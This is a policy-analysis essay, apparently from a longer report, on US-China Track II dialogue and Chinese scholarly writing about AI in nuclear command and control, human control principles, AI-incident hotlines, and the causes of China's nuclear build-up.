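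Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said that neither team published anything about it for the first few years. Early on, each side wrote memos explaining how it thought AI could fail. The memos were meant to address the risk that American or Chinese officers might skip their own safety checks because they believed the other military did not understand AI's flaws and would deploy it anyway.

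Memos can weaken this argument only if the people who buy and test weapons hear about them. Even if a Chinese scholar writes in a memo that a neural network can misidentify a target, a PLA officer with a deadline may not delay a system to fix the problem.

The teams also played through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford, said they started with simple scenarios and included AI and nuclear use from the first attempt. In her own scenarios, she made it impossible to tell which country had caused the accident. At later meetings, Americans and Chinese played on mixed teams and dealt with an AI mistake that threatened to escalate a conventional war.

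Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber policy, took part in the games and said they had shown him that AI could quickly give commanders better information but also create uncertainty that led to escalation. By his account, nearly everyone there kept insisting on human control. He concluded that countries should show restraint in both developing and using military AI.

Lu's conclusion supports the scholars who fear automatic escalation, but the games made that conclusion likely by having players respond to an accident that neither side wanted. A game in which one side deliberately escalated to win a concession would have better tested the PLA textbook's claim that a state can steer a crisis. According to Schneider, the two sides sometimes proposed different scenarios, which revealed what each considered most dangerous. She did not say publicly how the scenarios differed.

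### The same words with different meanings

Early in the dialogue, the participants found that they were using the same English terms to mean different things. Xiao said the team was encouraged that the five established nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussion.

The AI teams discussed six terms at their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared the definitions their governments had published without trying to merge them. This was easier than agreeing on shared definitions, and each team then wrote its own glossary. The American one, Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, came out on 30 August 2024, and the team added nine terms in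 March 2025 and one in January 2026.

American policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition to the United Nations, covering only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would be autonomous only under the American definition. If both governments promised to ban autonomous weapons, China could keep the drone and the United States would have to give it up.

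"Meaningful human control" is the term that matters most for nuclear weapons. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS who joined the terminology group in 2023, said the teams wanted to agree on a definition and to learn how different technical traditions and security cultures led each side to its own understanding of the term. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang also asks what such control means in practice.

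In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao, another CISS fellow, responds to a proposal by Melanie Sisson of Brookings for deciding which dangers to tackle first. Sun distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless someone stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises it as it acts. He says that nuclear command must use one of the first two.

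Taken literally, Sun's wording would allow a system that launched missiles unless an officer intervened in time. He surely did not mean that, since he also supports the principle that people must control nuclear weapons. He may have been thinking of other tasks in nuclear command, such as sorting warnings, where an officer could correct a mistake later. A treaty that used his wording would still need to specify which tasks it covered.

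Sun also warns that in many systems that officially have a human in or on the loop, the person gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. He wants governments to be able to demonstrate that human control is genuine. Ding and Jiang made a similar point about Israel's Lavender system.

Chinese participants also use "red line" in different senses. Sun uses it for military uses of AI that every major power should rule out. Xiao, replying to Sisson in the same publication, uses it for subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on, and asks both countries not to add more. An American who heard both Sun and Xiao call for clear red lines could easily think they wanted the same thing.

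### Credit for the leaders' statement

By spring 2024 the Brookings team was reporting several points of agreement with the Chinese participants. By the team's account, both sides held that weapons using AI should follow the laws of war, attacking only military targets and avoiding excessive harm to civilians, and should operate under appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that people, not AI, should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In the webinar, Xiao was more cautious than the Americans and spoke of trying to establish a degree of consensus on military uses.

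In November 2024 Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear use, and the American organisers have claimed some of the credit. Kahl told the webinar that his team was proud the presidents had endorsed a principle that emerged in its discussions. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* claims that five years of these talks laid the groundwork for the decision.

Other American accounts give more credit to officials. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Washington promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises later that year. American officials then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2026) credits a year of official diplomacy.

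These accounts are compatible, because officials may have used ideas or wording that scholars had already tried out. But the United States had its policy two years before the statement, so the question is whether the dialogue influenced Beijing. It might have done so by showing Chinese officials that they would give up little by making the promise, since Su had found that Chinese experts generally accepted the principle already.

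The Chinese texts offer little support for the claim that unofficial (Track II) talks influenced the two presidents' consensus. In the June 2026 report, Sun attributes the consensus to the presidents and describes Track II as a supplementary channel. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the same report that unofficial talks have had a tangible effect on policy, but gives no example. The organisers can show that their participants agreed on the principle before the leaders did. That makes some influence plausible, but they have not published evidence that Xi's advisers relied on their work.

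### The second strike in the Chinese team's report

Qi's essay contains the team's clearest statement on the survival of nuclear forces. He argues that AI-aided reconnaissance makes it "both a possibility and a temptation" to deprive a rival of its second strike, and that the weaker side could in theory have to choose between using its weapons and losing them.

Qi agrees with Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing, but he does not discuss how well American sensors work against mountains, tunnels or submarines. His essay is therefore better evidence that the fear has come up in the dialogue than that it is correct.

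He suggests that promises not to use nuclear weapons first, including mutual ones, would make the balance more stable. This matches Chinese policy, but an American president could keep such a promise and still attack Chinese launchers with conventional missiles. A promise that protected the launchers would have to rule out attacks on nuclear forces with any weapon, and Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

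Qi thinks the idea of keeping a machine away from the launch button is too simple, because AI may enter nuclear command systems at many points, from the sensors to the advice that reaches a leader. Sun proposes that China and the United States break nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts into steps and identify the risks of each. He writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and that the two countries should also consider AI's possible benefits.

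Under such a scheme, the governments might let AI discard harmless satellite signals but forbid it from recommending a retaliatory strike. Compliance would be difficult to check, because neither government would let the other read the code. Sun expects mutual transparency on nuclear weapons to be difficult for some time and advises against rushing into detailed military talks.

Sun is also sceptical about separating nuclear forces from conventional ones. In his reply to Sisson, he writes that many missiles, bombers and communications satellites serve both purposes, so separating them may be impractical or even counterproductive. He would rather improve each side's ability to judge what the other is doing during a crisis, for example through joint arrangements for sharing information.

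This suits China, because the DF-26 is one such missile. It would also be demanding for both armed forces, which would have to share information about their movements while preparing to fight each other. China could make the DF-26 less dangerous without US help by keeping the nuclear and conventional versions at different bases.

Qi also writes that each country hopes the new technology will produce changes in its favour, so neither is simply defending the status quo. This is fairly frank for an essay that repeats Beijing's position that it does not seek an AI arms race. It is also a reason to doubt that reassurance alone would slow the competition. Two governments that only feared each other might both stop if each could prove its intentions were defensive, but a government that expects to gain from the race has less reason to stop.

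### Jiang and Sisson on attacks by machines

In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi visited Washington, Jiang and Sisson each published proposals for the dialogue. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents the proposals as a Chinese and an American view of acceptable uses of AI in national security. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their recommendations.

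Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants to protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He asks for a shared definition of meaningful human control, because the two countries could otherwise use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

Sisson argues that only people should have the authority to launch an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

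Both proposals do more to address attacks that a machine starts than attacks that a person orders. Kahl earlier suggested a stricter rule, a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

| Cyber attack on the other side's nuclear command system | Sisson | Jiang | Kahl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI starts it without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A person orders it and AI carries it out | Not forbidden | Depends on what counts as autonomous | Forbidden |
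| A person orders it and carries it out without AI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

For Chinese planners, an attack ordered by an American president would be the most dangerous kind, because it could be the start of a first strike. Human control makes an accidental attack less likely but doesn't protect the command system from a deliberate one. Kahl's pledge would cover more cases, but neither country could easily verify it, because an intruder's program might use AI without the victim finding out.

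The narrower rule may still be more useful if it is the one governments would keep. Military planners might refuse to give up every option against an enemy's command system, but still agree that software should not attack it without an order. They have reason to want that rule, because software that attacked without permission could draw their own country into a nuclear crisis it had not chosen.

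Jiang also describes how two defensive systems could start a conflict. A Chinese program might detect suspicious activity in a military network and automatically disable the server it came from. If that server belonged to the United States, a US program might treat the loss as an attack and retaliate against the Chinese network. Both programs would have worked as designed, and officers on both sides would see damage from a foreign cyber attack. Jiang warns that such exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

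The loop depends on the defences being able to act outside their own networks. If the Chinese program could only block suspicious traffic and isolate its own computers, the American server would keep working and the American program would have nothing to respond to. Governments could therefore reduce the danger by allowing automatic defence inside their own networks and requiring a person's approval for any action outside them. This rule would be easier to define than meaningful human control, although attackers would benefit from the delay.

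### A hotline for AI incidents

Jiang's other proposal is a dedicated military hotline. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating what had happened. If automated exchanges are too fast for people, a call would not stop them, but it could affect whether leaders treated the damage as an act of war.

Other members of the Chinese team had already supported the idea. Dong cites the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy. The two countries set up a direct link in 1963 and used it during the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973. In her account, the link more than once gave leaders a few hours before they made an irreversible decision, though it settled none of their disputes. She wants a similar pause when a fake video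 appears during a crisis, because making one can take minutes while experts may need days or weeks to examine it.

Qi's version is the most practical. He would limit the hotline to finding out whether an anomaly is real or faked and whether it is spreading, and leave blame for later. Officials would exchange a short set of facts, such as when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident they were about its source and what they had done to contain it.

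Chinese officials have not always answered the lines that already exist. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman as saying the leadership may take days or longer to agree on a response. Xiao wrote in her reply to Sisson that both sides should keep official channels open even during a crisis. Her advice applies to her own government as much as to Washington, although she does not say so.

A calculation with invented figures shows how silence affects what the other side can learn from a hotline. Suppose that an AI program has damaged an American network and that Washington sees a 10 per cent chance that Beijing ordered the attack. If Beijing did order it, there is a 40 per cent chance that it would call and pretend the damage was an accident.

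| Chance that Beijing would call within an hour if it were innocent | Chance of a deliberate attack after a call | Chance of a deliberate attack after an hour's silence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 57% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row Washington learns nothing, because an innocent China is no more likely to call than a guilty one. A reliable hotline is more informative, but it makes silence more alarming. If Beijing usually called at once but this time its leaders were still deliberating, Washington could mistake the delay for guilt. The two governments should therefore agree in advance how long a reply may take.

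Qi's short list of facts might help with this, because the leadership could approve the form in peacetime and let a duty officer fill it in without taking a political position. The Party might not give an officer that freedom, since even naming the affected sector could reveal a weakness. Kahl also suggests agreeing on ways to verify texts and voices, because an AI program could imitate a general on the line.

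The governments have since moved towards the idea. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, writes that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents in its account of the September summit. She describes such steps as voluntary confidence-building measures without enforcement or verification. Jiang's paper appeared too late to have much influence on the decision, but Qi had published his proposal in June.

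### Known positions and different audiences

CISS has close ties to the Chinese government and says it does research for several ministries, including the Foreign Ministry. These ties give its scholars a way to pass ideas to officials, but also a reason not to embarrass them. When the scholars tell Americans that people must control nuclear weapons, they are repeating a position that Xi has endorsed, so Americans can learn little from the statement about what the scholars think privately or what the PLA is building.

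The participants' remarks are more informative when they go beyond the official position or contradict each other. Sun volunteered that human control is often symbolic and that a ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. In the webinar, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Xiao responded that some Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming. Such differences suggest that the participants were not all repeating an agreed position.

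Jiang has also given different advice to Chinese readers. In their 2025 article, Ding and Jiang recommended that China greatly strengthen its ability to use AI in war, so that it could defend itself if necessary. They also called for global rules on military AI and more cooperation with the United States, which a government can pursue while arming itself. But AsiaOne's account of Jiang's paper for the dialogue mentions only the limits and the hotline, so an American who read only that account would get an incomplete picture of his views.

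The invitations also affect what Americans hear. People who join a dialogue about shared dangers are likely to believe that those dangers exist and that talking can reduce them. A PLA planner who thought AI would help China win a war quickly would have little reason to attend, and even less to explain that view to Americans. The concern about escalation that Chinese participants express may therefore be sincere but not typical of the Chinese armed forces.

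The American participants have accepted some of these limits. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former official who has taken part for years, said the talks rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Track II participants could explore ideas but not set policy, and governments could deny any connection to the results. That makes it easier to discuss a nuclear crisis, but it also means neither side can hold the other to anything a participant says.

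The limits were visible in the webinar when a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed and nobody answered at first. Schneider then said no one on the panel could speak for either military. She added that Washington had published policies on military AI and that the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from the Chinese side.

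## What Chinese writers propose and what Beijing has done

Some Chinese scholars who write about AI and nuclear weapons want a nuclear force that could lose more weapons and still retaliate. Others want limits on what AI may do, agreed with Washington or through the United Nations. Beijing has expanded its nuclear force quickly and has accepted only loosely worded limits.

### Proposals to strengthen the force

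Writers who expect AI to expose China's missiles tend to recommend improving them. In March 2025 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a foreign policy think tank, published an article on American use of AI in nuclear command. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary, the article argues that this use threatens China's ability to retaliate and raises the requirements for its deterrent. It predicts that China will respond by making its missiles more mobile and better at getting through defences.

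Better mobility and better penetration multiply each other's effect. Suppose that China has 100 missiles, that 20 per cent survive a first strike and that 50 per cent of those get past the interceptors, so ten arrive. If better mobility raises the survival rate to 30 per cent and better penetration raises the share that get past the interceptors to 75 per cent, 22 or 23 arrive. China would need 225 of the old missiles to achieve the same result. The spare command networks that writers in the *Journal of Intelligence* recommended serve the same purpose, since a missile that survives is useless if no order reaches it.

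The Shanghai argument moves quickly from American AI to a Chinese build-up. The danger to China comes from software that speeds up targeting, not from programs that sort warnings for an American president, which do not find Chinese launchers. Beijing cannot easily tell from outside which kind Washington is installing.

Some Chinese writers recommend that China arm and negotiate at the same time. In a 2021 article that Su translates, Wang Baolei and Liu Yangyue urged China to take an active part in UN talks on "killer robots". They also wanted it to develop highly intelligent robots in civilian fields first, so that the armed forces could use the technology later.

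### Proposals to limit AI

Long Kun and Xu Nengwu made the most sweeping proposal in 2022. Besides their proposed ban on nuclear-armed unmanned vehicles, they wanted the nuclear powers to sign agreements prohibiting AI in nuclear command systems. They feared that people would lose control of the weapons, and a complete ban is the simplest way to prevent that. But it would also rule out software that discards false alarms and networks that repair themselves after an attack, which other Chinese military writers hope to use.

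Jiang proposes banning nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms in stages. China and the United States would first promise not to deploy such weapons in hotspots such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would then consult other countries and eventually discuss a treaty. Beijing would give up little by making the promise, because its known nuclear forces consist of silos and crewed submarines, bombers and launchers. Compliance would be difficult to verify, since an unmanned submarine could wait outside the strait and enter within hours. The governments would also need to define "unmanned platform" carefully, because every missile is unmanned after launch.

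Luo Xi worried more about deliberate attacks, in which autonomous software would help a stronger country disable a weaker one's nuclear forces. Luo therefore proposed in 2019 that nuclear powers adopt no first use and make clear that their autonomous weapons would not attack each other's nuclear infrastructure. In 2021, Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun suggested a similar pledge that also covered satellites and critical national infrastructure. They also wanted to ban tests of autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

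The pledge on satellites would protect the Chinese satellites that warn of an attack, but it could also harm China because it would protect the American satellites that look for Chinese launchers. Under either version of the pledge, an American president could still order a crewed bomber to attack a missile base.

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng doubted in 2021 that governments would reach a binding treaty in one step. They expected countries to agree on a minimum standard for lethal autonomous weapons and then build up non-binding rules, or "soft law", such as codes of conduct. They admitted that this might help with the ethical problems but would do little for strategic stability. They thought the best course might be to draw a red line before a fierce arms race began. Lonergan now describes the two countries' competition over AI as fierce, so much of that opportunity has probably passed.

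Zhang and Du suggested that governments will accept limits on a weapon that has little military value and dreadful effects, but rarely on one that could decide a war. By this test, a ban on unmanned nuclear bombers has a reasonable chance. None of these authors proposes banning AI that finds missile launchers, which would have almost no chance. Scholars who fear tracking can ask Washington to promise not to attack what its sensors find, but if they doubt such promises, their remaining option is to build a stronger force, as the first group recommends.

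### Where the proposals conflict

Zhang and Du also want research on autonomous weapons to be more open and under strict international supervision. But China's deterrent has long depended on an attacker's uncertainty. For example, inspectors who learned how an autonomous decoy vehicle behaved could help American analysts tell it from a real launcher. A weaker nuclear power therefore has more to lose from transparency than a stronger one, even if it has no aggressive plans to hide.

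A similar problem affects Jiang's proposal that both countries refrain from cyber attacks on the AI in each other's nuclear command systems and from corrupting its data. One way for China to hide its launchers is to corrupt an American model's training data. If the same American system warned of Chinese launches and tracked launchers on the road, China would have to give up that form of deception to keep the promise. Jiang raises the related difficulty that nuclear command networks include many civilian and dual-use parts, and suggests that the two sides explore how to tell these apart.

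Building more weapons can also make limits harder to negotiate. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. According to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, one of the main obstacles to extending it was American concern that the US arsenal was too small, given China's build-up. If Washington now adds weapons or sensors, Chinese writers will have new evidence for their original fear.

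The conflict is smaller for some kinds of military spending. Tunnels and backup command links help China retaliate without making it easier for China to attack first, and they let leaders wait for better information. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see similar benefits in no first use, because a country that only retaliates can have a simpler command system and feels less pressure to act quickly. Those benefits depend on its leaders trusting that their forces could retaliate after an attack. Keeping several hundred silo-based missiles ready to launch on warning would also protect the deterrent, but it would make a false alarm more dangerous and look more threatening to Washington.

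Many Chinese writers also distrust arms control. Wang Meili and Du Chenjie argued in 2021 that the United States took part in talks on autonomous weapons partly to gain time to build an absolute lead. Su finds that the dominant view in China is still that arms control could limit the country's power. Chinese writers who propose restraint therefore have to persuade sceptics in Beijing as well as Washington.

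### Official positions

China set out its official view in a 2021 position paper on regulating military AI. Lonergan quotes its warning that military AI systems could deepen "strategic miscalculation", escalate conflicts and damage the global strategic balance, the same dangers that the pessimistic scholars describe. China also stated that weapons must be under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. As Su points out, it did not explicitly apply this to nuclear weapons or say whether a person must take part in every decision within a nuclear command system.

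Su thought Beijing was unlikely to propose restrictions on developing military AI because the PLA was adopting it so quickly. One of the Chinese texts in Su's bibliography criticises the government for the resulting vagueness. It argues that China was early to support regulating autonomous weapons but had not explained whether it wanted to ban them or permit them under controls, which made it harder for China to influence the rules.

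In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer statement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It covers only the final decision, not the software that informs it, and does not define human control. It also provides for no inspections or penalties and does nothing to stop either country from attacking the other's nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

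Perry World House goes further and argues that governments have readily disavowed machines that launch nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing them. On this view, the 2024 statement is a declaration of principle. It still has some value, because a government that later gave a machine launch authority would openly contradict its own leader.

Jiang wants the two presidents to reaffirm the principle. He writes that it should secure the national leadership's absolute control and prevent "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions. That aim appeals to the Communist Party, which already insists on commanding the armed forces.

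According to Jiang, China's November 2025 white paper on arms control was the first to devote a chapter to security in outer space, cyberspace and AI. He takes this as a sign that China will negotiate more actively over new technology. He adds that Beijing blames the threat on the unilateral behaviour of particular countries rather than on the technology. This position allows China to develop the same systems while objecting to American ones.

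Much of Jiang's discussion of the white paper concerns satellites. The white paper opposes using commercial satellites to intervene in other countries' wars, a position Jiang connects with Starlink, the satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX. He fears that Starlink could carry weapons as part of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system. Jiang mentions no promise in the white paper about AI in nuclear command, and his own proposals on that subject go well beyond anything he attributes to the government.

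China's security officials also worry about threats to the Party. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major risks, beginning with threats to China's political system and ideology, such as political rumours written cheaply by AI.

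Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability. He wrote that some countries could now find large numbers of software flaws and link them into complete attacks, endangering China's critical information systems. He mentioned AI's effect on military operations, but Martin reports no discussion of nuclear weapons. Chen's ministry handles intelligence and political security, so the order of his list reflects its work and is weak evidence of what worries the PLA.

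### The AI talks of 2026

Official US-China talks on AI stopped after a single meeting in May 2024. Trump visited China in May 2026, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an AI dialogue between the two governments. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that the Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep non-state actors such as terrorists from getting powerful models.

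Chinese scholars suggested a wider agenda. Cai Cuihong, who had argued in 2022 that nuclear deterrence would survive AI, proposed discussing red lines for AI in nuclear command, among other subjects. She warned that China would not accept rules the United States had written alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could lead the rest of the world towards an effective system of rules.

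The two governments put economic officials in charge of the AI talks. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's Commerce Ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation system, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can discuss commercial models and export controls, but they have no authority over missile forces. If the talks are to cover early warning or nuclear command, both governments will have to bring in military officials.

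After the summit, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese account also stated that "AI must be kept under human control". This is broader than the 2024 wording because it applies to all AI, but vaguer because it does not specify which decision people must make.

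Three days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the dialogue was integral to a "relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. He also called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo probably used "strategic stability" as the holistic school does, to mean the steadiness of the whole relationship. An American nuclear specialist might take the phrase as a promise to discuss missiles and first strikes.

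EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had yet publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold for alerts, one side could report every minor malfunction and the other only disasters, and officials would not know how to interpret a message or the lack of one.

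The next table compares the scholars' main proposals with what Beijing has done.

| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Nearest official step |
|---|---|---|
| More mobile missiles that penetrate defences better | American tracking and missile defence | A larger force with new missiles and silos |
| People decide on nuclear use | A machine or unauthorised person launching | Joint statement with the United States in 2024 |
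| No AI in nuclear command | False warnings and loss of control | No agreement |
| No nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles | Accidents and loss of control | No agreement |
| No autonomous attacks on nuclear facilities | Loss of the ability to retaliate | No agreement |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | One side mistaking an accident for an attack | Agreement with the United States in September 2026 |

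Beijing has agreed to the steps that require the least of it. Its military build-up is a much larger commitment and could be a response to the danger in the first row of the table.

### Why the arsenal is growing

The March 2025 Shanghai article treats the growth of China's deterrent as a response to American technology. Many Chinese and American experts have explained the build-up similarly, usually citing missile defence and precise conventional weapons. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Tong Zhao (2024) accepts that such threats have influenced Chinese planning but doubts that they are the main cause. He gives four reasons of varying strength.

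Zhao argues that China's forces began to grow suddenly, though American forces had improved gradually. China did not expand its force much after Ronald Reagan announced a large missile defence programme in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. This is a good objection to the idea that every American advance produces a Chinese build-up. But China was much poorer then, and a small force may need to grow a lot to make up for a modest loss of survivability.

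If Beijing wants an average of 29 warheads to survive a first strike, the number it needs is 29 divided by the share it expects to survive.

| Share expected to survive | Warheads needed | Comparable figure for China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 | Estimate for 2019 |
| 4.7% | about 620 | Estimate for 2026 |
| 2.9% | 1,000 | American forecast for 2030 |

If better American sensors lowered the share of Chinese warheads expected to survive from 10 per cent to a little under 5, China would have to double its arsenal to keep the same number of survivors. The same fall of about five points from a starting share of 50 per cent would require only about 12 per cent more warheads. A large Chinese response to gradual American progress could therefore be reasonable if Beijing already thought its force was very vulnerable. The table does not show that Beijing reasoned this way. Beijing could have kept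 its estimate of 10 per cent and decided, perhaps for political reasons, that it wanted 62 survivors instead of 29.

Zhao also argues that silos are a poor answer to missile defence. China could have improved its decoys or built missiles that manoeuvre around interceptors, and Russia, with the same worry, developed new kinds of delivery system. But he grants that large numbers of silos may help prevent a disarming first strike, which AI-aided tracking could make possible. A country that no longer believed it could hide its launchers might well build missiles that did not need to be hidden, so his objection counts against missile defence as the reason for the silos and slightly in favour of tracking.

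His third reason is harder to answer. Shortly before foreign researchers discovered the new silos, senior Chinese specialists, including leading military ones, were still arguing that the deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvement. Many of them later said privately that they did not understand the military case for such a large expansion. Xi and his commanders may have had secret assessments that these experts never saw, but the decision to expand evidently did not come from a consensus among the people who write about nuclear strategy.

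Zhao's last reason is that Beijing did not blame the United States when the silos became known. State media dismissed them as windmills, the government said nothing, and officials later described the changes as measures for reliability and safety. If American weapons had been the main cause, he argues, China could have said so and put pressure on Washington. But Beijing is secretive about all its nuclear forces, so its silence is weaker evidence than it seems. The silence also fits poorly with Zhao's own explanation, since a government that wants to impress its rivals has a reason to publicize its new silos.

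That explanation is political. Zhao thinks Xi expected relations with the United States to worsen and came to believe that a larger force would make Washington accept China's political system and treat it as an equal. Xi also removed earlier leaders' limits on the military's nuclear plans. In 2016 he called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's status as a great power. Deng Xiaoping had said something similar in 1988 but kept the arsenal small, so the belief that nuclear weapons bring status cannot explain the change by itself. Zhao's account therefore depends mostly on Xi's growing fear of American hostility.

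Chinese leaders' fear of American hostility is hard to separate from their fear that China's missiles would not survive an attack. A leader who thinks war is unlikely can tolerate doubts about his ability to retaliate, as Chinese leaders did for decades. If he comes to expect a confrontation, he will see the same doubts as dangerous even if American sensors have not improved. China may therefore have begun expanding its arsenal when it did for political reasons, although concerns about survivability influenced what it built.

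AI probably did not prompt China's nuclear expansion. China was already building the desert silos in 2020, only about three years after Chinese writing on military AI began to grow quickly, and AI at that time could not reliably track a launcher through mountains. AI could be a stronger reason to continue the expansion, because the technology has improved so much since then. Outsiders still cannot be sure of China's motives, and Perry World House notes that a Chinese missile test over the Pacific in July 2026 drew renewed attention to that uncertainty.

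### The writings as evidence of Beijing's thinking

If the build-up surprised many of China's nuclear experts, their articles may not be a reliable guide to its leaders' plans. Zhao reports that policymaking has become more secretive under Xi and that traditional nuclear specialists have lost influence. None of the scholarly articles is official doctrine, and the Jamestown Foundation warns that studies of them have limited predictive value because Beijing discloses so little about its build-up or its plans for AI in nuclear weapons.

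The articles also contain little about China's own nuclear command system. Su found that Chinese discussion of such systems focuses on competitors, above all the United States. Secrecy is probably one reason, since an officer can write about an American project without revealing a Chinese one. Such articles can still hint at what their writers want for China. In 2022 Wang Yuanhang described Deep Green, an American project to predict an enemy's next move and offer a commander several plans, and recommended that China learn from the Pentagon agency behind it. The recommendation suggests interest in a similar tool but does not show that the PLA has one.

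Some of the ideas come from abroad. In 2020 Wen Lihao and Long Kun based their account of AI's nuclear uses on an article that James Johnson, a Western scholar, had published the year before. An American analyst who read both might mistake this borrowing for experts in two countries reaching the same conclusion independently. A borrowed belief can still be sincere, and Long went on to co-write the proposal to ban AI from nuclear command, so an analysis that began abroad became part of a Chinese argument about policy. But articles that share a foreign source should count as one piece of evidence.

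Authors may also write to influence foreigners. An article arguing that American AI forces China to build more missiles supports Beijing's position that Washington is to blame for the arms race. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has ties to the Ministry of State Security, called for "constructive strategic stability" on the day Trump's visit began. In September Xinhua reported that the Foreign Ministry had used almost the same phrase. The institute may have been repeating language that officials had already chosen.

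An engineer's article in *Ship Electronic Engineering*, where Wang published, is less likely to be messaging, because few diplomats read the journal. CSET studied working specialists because it thought they might reveal more than official plans. Their articles are most revealing when they admit a Chinese weakness. Wang, for instance, complained that the army had developed its command systems without a unified plan. Wei Jigang wrote that China had too few leading AI specialists and too little basic innovation. Su lists dependence on American technology among the problems that Chinese authors acknowledge.

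Even these admissions can be requests for money, but they are more informative than warnings about American weapons, which an author could publish whether or not anyone in the government believed them. An article is most informative when it embarrasses its author's employer, especially if the author gains nothing by it.

Chinese experts' writing has a mixed record of predicting what Beijing does. By 2023 Su had found broad agreement among them that people should make the final decision on nuclear use, and a year later Xi endorsed that principle. The experts did not foresee the hundreds of new silos. Other recommendations have not been adopted so far. According to Jiang, a joint study by Chinese and American specialists drew attention in 2021 to the danger of cyber attacks on nuclear command, but neither government adopted its points.
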